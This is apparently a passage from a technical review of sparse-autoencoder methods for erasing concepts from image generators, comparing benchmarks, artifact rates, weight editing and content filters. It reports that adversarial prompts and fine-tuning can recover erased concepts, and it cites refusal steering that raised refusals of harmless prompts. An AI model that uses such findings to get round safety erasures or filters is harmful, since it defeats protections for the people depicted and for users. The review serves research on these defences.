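Concept erasure means stopping an image generator from producing a chosen concept, such as an artist's style or a particular person's face, while leaving its other abilities intact. Researchers also call it unlearning, although most of the methods in this section don't remove anything the model has learned.

A developer could remove every picture of a concept from the training data and retrain the generator from scratch, but for a large generator this is too expensive to repeat for each request. Weight-editing methods change the trained network instead. ESD fine-tunes it to steer away from the concept, UCE computes new weights for the layers that process the prompt, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the concept. Filters leave the generator unchanged and block certain prompts or finished images.

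Most SAE methods edit activations while the model generates an image and leave the weights unchanged, so the weights still contain everything the model learned about the concept. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, count this as an advantage, because detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. This is useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers, where only the company can switch an erasure on or off. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the SAE and generate the concept. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, acknowledge that their method is only practical where users have no direct access to the model.

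### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Most SAE methods for erasure are tested on the same benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas*. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built it from 20 photographs of each of 20 objects, using an online service to redraw every photograph in 60 artistic styles. This produced 24,000 images, each with a known object and style. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the images and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. Later papers use 50 of the styles.

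To test a method, researchers erase one concept, generate images from prompts such as "An image of dogs in Cartoon style", and have the classifiers label them. If the erased concept is dogs, the three main measures are:

- Unlearning accuracy, the share of images from prompts for dogs in which the classifier does not recognise a dog.
- In-domain retention, the share of images from prompts for the other 19 objects in which it recognises the right object.
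- Cross-domain retention, the share of images in which it recognises the right style.

When a style is erased, objects and styles swap roles. Unlearning accuracy counts any image the classifier fails to recognise as a success, including one that the edit has ruined. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that several SAE methods often produce visible artifacts.

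### How SAeUron removes a concept

SAeUron uses one SAE for objects and another for styles. It works as follows:

1. Generate images from simple prompts, 80 per object, with the name of a style added to each. At all 50 denoising steps, record the output of one cross-attention block, a part of the U-Net through which the prompt influences the image.
2. Train a BatchTopK SAE on these activations. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active at each of the 16 × 16 positions.
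3. For the concept to be erased, score every feature at every denoising step and select those with the highest scores.
4. While the model generates a new image, encode the block's activations, multiply the coefficients of the selected features by a negative number, and decode the result. Add back the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

Cywiński and Deja chose the blocks by switching off each one in turn. Switching off one block damaged the objects most, and switching off another almost eliminated the style.

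The score compares a feature's share of all activity on images with the concept to its share on images without it:

score = (feature's average with the concept / sum of all averages with it) − (feature's average without the concept / sum of all averages without it)

Suppose the concept is cats and the dictionary has only three features. The average coefficients below are made up.

| Feature | Average on cats | Average on other images | Share on cats | Share on other images | Score |
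|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fur | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Soft light | 2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SAeUron would select the ear feature. The fur feature is twice as active on cats as on other images, but the dictionary as a whole is also twice as active on cats, so the fur feature scores zero. This keeps features that fire on many concepts from dominating the ranking. SAeUron also excludes features that fire unusually often.

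The edit to a selected feature is

new coefficient = γ × (average coefficient on images with the concept) × old coefficient

where γ is the negative multiplier. It applies only where the old coefficient is above the feature's average over all the validation images. If the ears feature has a coefficient of 5 and γ is −1, the new coefficient is −1 × 4 × 5 = −20. This does much more than remove the ears. It pushes the activation far in the opposite direction, to a negative coefficient that the SAE's encoder would never produce.

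Setting the features to zero hardly works. In a test on cats, dogs and towers, zeroing up to 30 features per object gave an unlearning accuracy of at most 9%, while using 30 features with a multiplier of −20 gave 97%. This fits Sharma's result for aircraft, where zeroing a single feature changed none of the classifier's predictions. The rest of the concept may lie in features that the score didn't select, or in the 18% of the variance that the object SAE leaves unexplained and SAeUron adds back.

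### SAeUron against methods that change the weights

Cywiński and Deja compared SAeUron with the results that Zhang and colleagues had published for nine other methods. For SAeUron and four methods that change the weights, the percentages were:

| Method | Styles: unlearning | Styles: in-domain | Styles: cross-domain | Objects: unlearning | Objects: in-domain | Objects: cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
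| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

For styles, SAeUron clearly strikes the best balance between removing the target style and preserving the others. ESD removes slightly more, but it also spoils about a fifth of the images in other styles. For objects, SalUn is better than SAeUron on all three measures. ESD and UCE remove objects more reliably than SalUn or SAeUron, but they also remove much of what the model should have kept.

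The style results depend on training the SAE on prompts that name the benchmark's styles. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on prompts for only half of these styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for those styles but 51% for the rest, and in-domain retention for the rest fell to 67%. They take this as evidence that SAEs generalise, which is partly true, but an artist's style left out of the training prompts would still appear in about half of the images.

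SAeUron is more practical for erasing many concepts because each one requires only a new selection of features. The weight-editing methods need a new round of optimisation for each concept, and their retention drops as the erasures accumulate. With 49 of the 50 styles erased at once, SAeUron's unlearning accuracy was 99.3% and the remaining style was still recognisable in 96.7% of its images, averaged over three choices of the style to keep. The SAE slows generation by about 2%.

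### Why objects are harder

One feature and a multiplier of −1 were enough to erase each style. Erasing an object took between one and 30 features, and 11 of the 20 objects needed at least 20. The multipliers for objects ranged from −5 to −30.

A style looks much the same all over an image, so a single feature can represent it, but the object features that SAeUron selects tend to represent parts, such as ears or paws. As with the bird's striped belly, the concept is split across several features. To erase the concept of a dog, one has to find enough of these features, and some of them also represent parts of other animals.

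SAeUron's results vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After SAeUron erased humans, the classifier still recognised a human in 91% of the images from prompts for humans. The corresponding figures were 73% for statues and 67% for trees. Erasing cats worked almost perfectly, but the classifier then recognised none of the dogs and only 3% of the rabbits. In-domain retention for this erasure was still 88%, because the other 17 objects were mostly unharmed. Anyone checking an erasure for damage should therefore start with the most similar concepts.

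Cywiński and Deja traced part of the problem with cats and dogs to a feature that the score selects for both animals during the first ten of 100 denoising steps. This feature fires on the animals' heads. They point out that weight-editing methods also confuse similar classes, but those methods provide no list of features to inspect.

### Assigning one feature to each concept

SAEmnesia tries to gather each concept into a single feature. It starts from an ordinary SAE and assigns each of the benchmark's 70 objects and styles to the feature with the highest score for it. It then continues training with labels, which it takes from the prompts. For every concept present in a training example, the loss includes

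−log σ(v)

where *v* is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 at v = 0 and 0.05 at v = 3, so training pushes the feature to fire strongly whenever its concept is present.

This term doesn't penalise the feature for firing when its concept is absent. An L1 penalty discourages that indirectly, and another term discourages object features from rising and falling with style features. Nothing specifically stops the cat feature from firing on dogs, and Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects still interfere with each other.

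The percentages for erasing objects were:

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| SAeUron, as published | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAeUron, rerun for comparison | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |

Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia improves on SAeUron by 9.2 points. Their baseline is their own rerun of SAeUron with its public code and checkpoints. The rerun removed more than the published version but retained much less. The gain over the published average is only 1.5 points. SAEmnesia is much better than the published SAeUron at removing objects but worse at keeping everything else. SalUn still has the highest average of the four.

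The clearer benefit is that SAEmnesia is easier to tune. SAeUron requires choosing both the number of features and the multiplier, so testing 30 feature counts with seven multipliers takes 210 evaluations per object. SAEmnesia takes only seven, because only the multiplier has to be chosen. It also works better when several objects are erased. After nine objects, its unlearning accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But average retention was only 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron, so both models had become much worse at generating what they were meant to keep.

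Adversarial prompts lowered unlearning accuracy for objects from 83.7% to 34.2% with SAeUron and from 97.6% to 57.5% with SAEmnesia.

A concept outside the 70 has no assigned feature. One can retrain the SAE with the new label or use the highest-scoring feature, as SAeUron does, but that loses the main advantage of supervised training.

### Training concepts apart

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, May 2026) introduces SAEParate, which uses labels to train the codes of different concepts to be dissimilar, while letting each concept use several features.

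It first makes one vector per training example, by averaging the feature values before TopK over all positions in the image. Positions that attend strongly to the concept's word in the prompt get more weight, so an average for "dog" mostly reflects the dog and not the lawn. A contrastive loss then pulls together vectors with the same label and pushes apart the others. If an example has one partner with the same label, at cosine similarity *s*, and one example with another label, at similarity *r*, the loss is

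−log[e^(s/0.07) / (e^(s/0.07) + e^(r/0.07))]

With both similarities at 0.8, this is 0.69. Lowering *r* to 0.6 reduces it to 0.06, so a modest separation removes most of the penalty. SAEParate also adds a nonlinear layer to the encoder, because a single layer may not be flexible enough to separate concepts that overlap in the activations. The decoder remains a weighted sum of atoms.

On objects, SAEParate reached 95.2% unlearning accuracy, 95.9% in-domain retention and 94.3% cross-domain retention. The average of 95.1% is slightly above SalUn's 94.3%, and on styles the average was 99.0%. Different objects no longer shared any of the selected features. Buildings needed three features where SAeUron had used 20, and humans needed four instead of 25. The multipliers were also far smaller, mostly between −0.1 and −1. (They aren't strictly comparable, because the formula also multiplies by the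 feature's average coefficient, which may differ between the two SAEs.)

The contrastive loss accounts for most of the gain. In an experiment with an eighth of the training prompts, the loss alone raised unlearning accuracy from 58% to 84%. The extra layer alone lowered accuracy to 48%, but using both raised it to 96%.

SAEParate's lead is largest on a harder task, which is to remove a combination such as dogs in cartoon style while keeping the model able to draw dogs in other styles and other things as cartoons. Averaged over one measure of removal and three of retention, SAEParate scored 94.5%, SalUn 65.7%, SAeUron 56.9% and an adapted version of SAEmnesia 51.6%. The comparison favours SAEParate, though, because Kim and colleagues trained its SAE for this task with the target combinations as labels, made sure that they filled at least a fifth of every batch, and gave extra weight to separating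 them from combinations that share an object or a style. The result shows that an SAE can learn to isolate fairly arbitrary combinations if they are named before training, but not that the image generator had separate features for them.

### Writing the erasure into the weights

None of these improvements helps once the weights are public. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, published in August 2026, address this by using SAE features to guide fine-tuning. PEAK has three stages:

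1. Train an SAE on one block of the denoising network, and compare its coefficients on matched prompts with and without the concept. Keep the features that are strong at many denoising steps with the concept but not without it.
2. Make a copy of the network and fine-tune it. Run the original network partway through generating an image of the concept, and give both networks the same half-finished image.
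3. Discard the SAE and the original network, and release the fine-tuned copy.

The SAE stays fixed during fine-tuning and supplies the loss:

loss = average squared coefficient of the target features + 0.02 × average squared change in the other coefficients

The second average compares the copy with the original network. Without it, the quality of the images deteriorated badly.

Jiang and colleagues did not use UnlearnCanvas for their main results, so these can't go in the same table. After PEAK had erased Snoopy, a CLIP classifier recognised the character in 0% of the images, down from 94.8%, while accuracy on other characters and objects stayed about the same, at 94.8%. UCE did about as well, at 0.4% and 95.1%. PEAK's advantage is clearer for Van Gogh's style. Recognition of the style fell from 95.0% to 13.7%, while accuracy on other styles rose from 79.8% to 81.6%. UCE removed the style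 about equally well but reduced accuracy on other styles to 73.3%. Another method, TraSCE, cut recognition of Van Gogh to 1.0%, but accuracy on other styles fell to 57.2%.

Someone who downloads PEAK's model can't undo the erasure by deleting a component, which is an improvement over SAeUron. But the model may still contain knowledge of the erased concept. The loss only requires certain features of one block to stay inactive, so the network could in principle satisfy it while keeping information about the concept elsewhere. The main recovery tests also changed only the prompt. Someone with the weights could instead fine-tune the model on a few pictures of Snoopy, and measuring how quickly it relearns the character would be a better test of whether the knowledge is gone.

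### Erasing a person but not similar people

The problem with cats and dogs becomes more serious when the concept is a person. A model that stops drawing Barack Obama should still be able to draw Joe Biden. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, November 2026) proposes doing this by editing the prompt's representation in CLIP's text encoder, before it reaches the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

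They train one SAE on the encoder's ninth layer and use it for every person. For each target, they compare prompts that name the person with prompts that name others, and select 48 features that distinguish the two groups consistently. At each token position, μ is the average code for the other prompts, and *d* is the direction of length 1 from this average to the average for the target, using only the selected features. For a new token with code *z*, the method computes

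α = (z − μ) · d, or 0 if this is negative

z′ = z − αd

The first line measures how far the token lies from μ towards the target, and the second subtracts exactly that amount. For example, let μ = (1, 1) and d = (0.8, 0.6). A token with the code (4, 2) differs from μ by (3, 1), so α is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The new code is (4, 2) − 3·(0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 0.2), whose difference from μ has no component towards the target. A token with α = 0.5 would lose only 0.5, and one with α = 0 would not change. Methods that subtract a fixed amount would change all three tokens equally, and a large enough amount would push the third well past the average.

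Shivam and colleagues tested erasure on eight celebrities, each with four similar people, such as other technology executives for Elon Musk. They used a face-recognition model to compare the faces drawn after erasure with those drawn by the unedited model. The average similarity was 0.16 for the erased people and 0.76 for the similar ones. These averages exclude images without a detectable face, which made up about a fifth of the images of erased people. The unedited model also draws some of the celebrities inconsistently. Across three prompt templates, the similarity between its pictures of the same person ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, so at the lower end the model had little consistent identity to erase.

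"CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Musk's name did, so the edit can also catch some prompts that describe him without naming him. Bill Gates, one of the four people similar to Musk, produced only a weak signal, so erasing Musk should only slightly change images generated from prompts about Gates.

One score takes the change to the target and subtracts the damage to similar people and generic prompts. When the face-recognition model measured the changes, the method scored 0.64, compared with 0.54 for UCE and 0.30 for SAeUron. When CLIP measured them, the method scored 0.296, only slightly ahead of the next-best method, Concept Steerers, which also uses SAEs and scored 0.279. The face-based score is more relevant here because CLIP also reacts to clothes and backgrounds.

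Shivam and colleagues also tested whether the SAE is needed by applying the same projection directly to the encoder's activations. This erased the target slightly better, but the similarity of other people's faces to the originals fell from 0.85 with the SAE to 0.72 without it. The SAE therefore helps by limiting the damage to similar people. Like SAeUron, the method leaves the weights unchanged, and they intend it for providers who run the model themselves.

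## Why detecting a concept is easier than removing it

Calling something "the dog feature" can mean three different things:

- It fires when the image contains a dog.
- It fires on the patches that show the dog.
- Turning it down removes the dog and leaves the rest of the image intact.

The first two claims can be true while the third is false. A feature can detect a dog just by responding to something that reliably appears with dogs, such as their ears. Removing the dog requires the feature to capture everything the model uses to draw one, and the later layers must still be able to process the edited activation.

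*Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano et al., June 2026) tested the third claim. Cassano is also the first author of SAEmnesia, one of the methods the paper criticises.

### How negative multipliers distort activations

SAeUron multiplies the selected coefficients by a negative number, because setting them to zero rarely removes an object. SAEmnesia uses the same edit. Suppose a patch's activation has a length of 100, and the ears feature has a coefficient of 5 and is at right angles to the rest of the activation. Setting the feature to zero shortens the activation to 99.9. With a multiplier of −10, scaled by the feature's average coefficient of 4, the new coefficient is −10 × 4 × 5 = −200, and the length becomes about 224. The later layers never received such out-of-distribution activations in training, so training did not determine how they should respond.

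To measure the effect, Cassano and colleagues generated an image of each object in UnlearnCanvas with and without erasure, and compared the activations of the patches where the SAE detected the object. They also tested two SAEs that edit by adding a fixed multiple of the atom at those patches. One was trained with G-SAE, a method that uses labels, which they adapted from language models. The other was the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo.

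A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, then checked the finished images for artifacts: blobs that break with the surrounding style, ghostly shapes, and images that are mostly one flat colour. Using each method's median multiplier for the activations, the results were:

| Method | Individual numbers outside the normal range | Lengths outside the normal range | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
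| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without erasure, the artifact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the first three methods edit, and 1% for SDXL Turbo. Normal activations had lengths of about 100, while some edited activations reached about 1,000.

Human annotators flagged artifacts in more of SAEmnesia's images than Qwen2-VL did. On a subset of 150 images, a majority of the 18 annotators saw artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and in none of the unedited ones. Qwen2-VL flagged 39.5% and 10.0% of the same images, respectively. The problem also extends beyond the benchmark's stylised pictures. When SAEmnesia removed nudity from photorealistic images using one feature, the artifact rate was 98%.

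The measurements are consistent with out-of-distribution activations causing the artifacts, but they don't prove it. G-SAE moved nearly every activation outside the normal range of lengths, yet it had the fewest artifacts. A direct test would be to scale the edited activations back to their original length and see whether the artifacts disappear.

The damage from SAeUron and SAEmnesia may have a second cause. As published, SAeUron adds back the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, but the formula in *Look But Don't Touch* omits this step. If the experiments omitted it too, some of the damage comes from poor reconstruction rather than the negative multiplier. Poor reconstruction can't explain all the damage, because the other two methods edit the original activation directly and also produce many artifacts.

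### Replacing patches instead of steering them

If the features are good at finding the object but bad at removing it, one can use them only for finding it. Patch embedding replacement (PER) does this in three steps:

1. Mark every patch on which at least one of the concept's features is above its average over a validation set.
2. Widen the marked area by one patch in each direction.
3. Replace the activation of each marked patch with that of an unmarked patch, picked at random from the same image, layer and denoising step.

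A made-up 4 × 4 grid shows how this works. The numbers are the coefficients of a dog feature whose average is 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Only D1 and D2 are above the average. Widening the area to neighboring patches, including diagonal ones, adds C1, C2, C3 and D3, which may contain the dog's outline. Each of these six patches then receives the activation of one of the other ten. D1 might get A4's activation, which comes from sky, and D2 might get D4's, which comes from grass.

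Each replacement is an activation the model produced for this image, so it already has a suitable length and usually the right style and lighting. There is no multiplier to tune. The arrangement can still be unusual, with sky in the middle of a lawn, for example, but the remaining layers and denoising steps can reduce the mismatch.

The percentages for erasing objects, before and after switching from steering to replacement, were:

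| Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 → 85.4 | 85.6 → 81.1 | 74.1 → 86.6 | 57.0 → 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 → 91.4 | 91.4 → 91.9 | 88.5 → 98.0 | 49.8 → 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 → 94.0 | 96.1 → 96.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 43.1 → 22.5 |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 13.9 → 14.4 | 85.6 → 86.1 | not measured | 61.0 → 8.0 |

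Replacement removed slightly fewer objects than SAeUron and SAEmnesia did by steering, but it kept the style much better and produced far fewer artifacts. With G-SAE, replacement also removed more objects, and its three benchmark scores averaged 95.3%, about the same as SAEParate and SalUn.

In a separate study, 26 people compared images from SAEmnesia with and without replacement. They preferred replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgments and steering in 42. The other 256 were ties, including 231 in which people rated both images as bad. The headline figure of 95.5% in favour of replacement excludes the ties.

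The benchmark scores alone are weak evidence about why replacement works. Filling SAEmnesia's marked patches with random noise, without widening the area, averaged 89.9%, compared with 91.0% when filling them with patches from the same image. Destroying the marked patches therefore seems almost enough for the benchmark. The evidence that natural activations matter comes from the artifact rates, but there is no published artifact rate for noise.

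### Where replacement falls short

The features locate objects less precisely than the method's success suggests. Without the widening step, SAeUron's unlearning accuracy fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. SAEmnesia's fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, and G-SAE's barely changed. Information about an object spreads to neighbouring patches, and SAeUron's features often represent only parts of it. Replacing each marked patch with the nearest unmarked one also worked worse than picking one at random, presumably because the nearest patches still contained some of the object. But widening also reduced SAeUron's cross-domain retention from 98.0% to 86.6%.

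Replacement doesn't help much when detection is poor. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. SAeUron's steering also failed to remove humans more often than any other object, so its features probably miss much of what the model uses to draw a person.

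On SDXL Turbo, neither method erased anything. The classifier failed to recognise 14% of the objects targeted for removal (the unlearning accuracy), but it also failed to recognise about 14% of the objects that the model was supposed to keep. Steering damaged most of the images without removing the objects. Replacement had a low artifact rate, but this is less impressive because the objects were still there.

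The choice of block could explain this failure. Cassano and colleagues edited up.0.1, which mainly sets colour and texture, while down.2.1 composes the scene. A feature in up.0.1 could mark a dog's location perfectly and still have no influence on whether the image contains a dog. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) first look for the block most strongly associated with the concept. In their example, features for nakedness were strongly active in down.2.1. They then suppress the concept's features in that block and fine-tune the block to match the corrected outputs. On SDXL Turbo, this removed four test concepts more often than the best competing method, by an average of 36 percentage points. Unlike Cassano and colleagues, they also changed the weights, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the block.

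Replacement doesn't make erasure harder to circumvent. After an attack with adversarial prompts, its unlearning accuracy was 28.3% with SAeUron's features and 56.2% with SAEmnesia's, both lower than with steering.

Replacement only needs a map of where the object is, and a linear classifier trained on labelled patches could also supply one. Until someone compares such a classifier with SAE features, the results show that the features can be useful detectors for erasure, but not that they are the best ones.

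### Distortion before any steering

An SAE can damage an image even when nobody edits a feature. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante found this in September 2026 while trying to put an upper limit on how often a model still produces a supposedly erased concept (*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

Attacks with adversarial prompts can't provide such a limit, because their success depends on the number of attempts. Against a model edited with UCE to stop it producing sexual images, the success rate was 0% with 100 attempts and 65% with 10,000. Mansi and colleagues instead sample prompt embeddings close to the concept and add margins for sampling and classifier error to the measured failure rates. They tested six erasure methods, none of which used an SAE. In 32 of 36 combinations of model, method and type of concept, their limit was higher than the success rate of every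 attack. In the other four, at least one attack's success rate exceeded the limit. They suspect these attacks used nearly meaningless prompts that their sampling didn't cover.

To sample embeddings close to a concept, they needed a direction that represents it. They first trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on the outputs of SDXL Turbo's text encoders. The average squared error was only 0.00006, but the images generated from the reconstructed embeddings were distorted, even when the cosine similarity to the original embedding was 0.95. At that similarity, about 10% of the squared length is in other directions, which the image generator may depend on.

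For the prompt "A melting clock on top of a table", turning down the clock feature removed the clock, but the picture was already distorted before the edit. Mansi and colleagues then switched to a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell prompts with the concept from prompts without it, and moved the embedding along the probe's direction. The result looked much cleaner.

The comparison is unfair to the SAE because the probe edited the original embedding, while the SAE replaced it with a reconstruction. Without an edit, adding back the reconstruction error would have left the image unchanged. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this problem by adding a feature's atom directly to the original activation. The evidence for the probe is also limited to a single figure with one prompt and no score. The experiment shows that one shouldn't discard the error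 when passing embeddings through an SAE, but it doesn't show that probes give better directions.

### The same gap in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of steering in language models. It compares ways to detect 500 concepts in text and ways to make two Gemma 2 models write about them. Detection scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Steering scores range from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

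| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering in this work, although Cassano and colleagues cite it as showing that SAEs excel at detection and underperform at steering. Choosing the feature with labelled examples made detection much better, but still only about as good as counting words, which scored 0.914. This large gain in detection didn't improve steering at all, which is better support for Cassano and colleagues' argument.

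Linear probes have an even wider gap between detection and removal than SAEs do, so the gap isn't specific to SAEs. Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose a dog adds (1, 1) to an activation and grass adds (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) detects dogs perfectly, because its dot product with the activation is 1 with a dog and 0 without one, whether or not there is grass. But if a picture contains a dog and no grass, subtracting (1, 0) from its activation leaves (0, 1), which is the activation for grass. Removing the dog requires subtracting (1, 1).

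A probe uses the same direction to detect a concept and to edit it. An SAE detects with its encoder weights and edits with a separate atom, so it could in principle do both well. This may be why SAEs steered better than probes in *AxBench*, although the clock example suggests the reverse for images.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found side effects that look more like the damage in images. They held a feature for refusing harmful requests at a high value in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft:

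| Value of the feature | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals didn't cause the lower accuracy. Nor did the feature's link to safety, since amplifying a philosophy feature did similar or greater damage. O'Brien and colleagues also kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so the drop didn't come from discarding it, which is what spoiled the clock picture.

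### Whether the cause is the same

In both kinds of model, stronger edits do more harm. In *AxBench*, models followed instructions less well as steering got stronger, and this was true of every steering method, including those that don't use an SAE. Out-of-distribution activations are a plausible common cause, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure whether their edits produced them and left the mechanism an open question.

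*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes a related mismatch. A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it is shorter than a normal activation and lacks the components that all activations share. An SAE decomposes it badly because it is unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. In image erasure, the mismatch is instead between the edited activation and those the image generator processed during training.

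Erasure uses strong edits for a different reason than *AxBench* and the refusal experiment, because it has to remove a concept rather than add one. If the selected features hold only part of what the model uses to draw a dog, setting them to zero leaves the rest. A strongly negative coefficient compensates for the missing features by overwhelming the patch. This part of the problem comes from incomplete features, so it should also affect attempts to remove a concept from a language model.

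The remedy is specific to images, because a picture of a dog usually has plenty of patches without a dog, and most of them can replace one another, unlike the words of a sentence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags a prompt, which would leave harmless requests unaffected. SAeUron's edit is already selective, since it applies only where a feature is above its average, but it still produces artifacts.

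### What might make steering cleaner

Cassano and colleagues tested erasing objects and nudity, but not styles. SAeUron uses a much weaker edit to erase them, so the artifact rates above may not apply to styles. Replacement is also poorly suited to styles, because a style covers the whole image and leaves few clean patches to copy.

Better features might make strong edits unnecessary for objects too. Labels alone haven't been enough, since SAEmnesia and G-SAE both use them and still produce artifacts in over 40% of images. SAEParate uses labels and also trains different concepts to have separate codes. Its multipliers are far smaller, so measuring its artifact rate would be the most useful next experiment.

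The results for language models can also be improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering on several of the sites came close to the *AxBench* score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though it still trailed prompting. Because their procedure keeps only the features that best match a tag and pass a check of their effect on the output, the result shows that some features steer well, but not that every concept has one that does. They call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

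It may also be possible to predict which features will steer cleanly. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured 300 features in each of four language models. Some statistics, such as how crowded the space around an atom is, helped predict how consistent the effects of steering would be and how much it would disturb other features. Choosing features this way improved both consistency and side effects in GPT-2, but only one of the two in the other models. The edits were mild, so the predictions may not hold for the larger multipliers used in erasure.

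Other methods change the edit instead of the features. *RASteer* (2026), which doesn't use an SAE, takes the direction for the unwanted concept, subtracts the part it shares with concepts the model should keep, and adapts the strength of the edit to the amount of overlap. PEAK uses SAE features only to guide fine-tuning, so it doesn't edit activations when the model generates images. Jiang and colleagues found that PEAK's images matched ordinary captions almost as well as the original model's, with a CLIP score of 26.46 compared with 26.63. That test covers images without the erased concept, whereas most of the artifact rates above come from images where the method had a concept to remove.

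## Filtering unsafe images and prompts

A content filter checks a prompt or a finished image and either allows or blocks it. Concept erasure instead changes what the generator produces, and a refusal is an answer that a language model writes itself. A filter can go wrong in only two ways, by blocking something harmless (a false positive) or by letting something harmful through. An edit inside the model can also spoil the output.

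Ordinary filters are fairly simple. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, tests a list of forbidden words, a classifier that uses the prompt's CLIP vector, and another that uses the image's CLIP vector. It also tests Q16, which compares the image's CLIP vector with learned vectors for risky and harmless content. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. LlavaGuard is a multimodal language model trained to rate images against a list of safety categories.

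SAE features could make such a filter easier to inspect, because an operator could see, for example, that a feature for blood led to the decision. Features of patch tokens would also show where in the image the problem is. One dictionary could serve many categories, since a new category needs only a new selection of features. This advantage is limited, because selecting features usually takes labelled examples, which can also be used to train a linear classifier with little compute.

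### One feature as a nudity detector

In a direct test on images, *D-Scope* used 77 labelled images to find the one feature, out of 18,432, that best separated nude from non-nude images in the diffusion transformer SANA-Sprint. An image's score is the average of the feature's 16 highest coefficients over 1,024 positions. The 118 test images came from different scenes and prompt templates, and 40 of them were meant to be confusing, with content such as swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs.

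The feature reached an AUROC of 0.980, meaning that the nude image scored higher in 98% of pairs of one nude and one non-nude image. The 35 nude and 83 non-nude images form 2,905 pairs, so about 58 were in the wrong order.

This doesn't determine the false-positive rate. The 58 wrong pairs could come from two harmless images that each outscore 29 nude ones. A threshold low enough to catch every nude image would then block two of the 83 harmless images, or 2.4%. But if the 58 pairs come from a single nude image that scores below 58 harmless ones, that threshold would block 70% of the harmless images. *D-Scope* sets no threshold and reports no false-positive rate. Even 2.4% would be a lot for a service where nudity is rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were nude, the filter would block about 240 harmless ones.

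The feature is computed from SANA-Sprint's activations while the model generates an image, so a company could use it to check its own generator's output, but not photographs that users upload.

### Sparse features against ordinary classifiers

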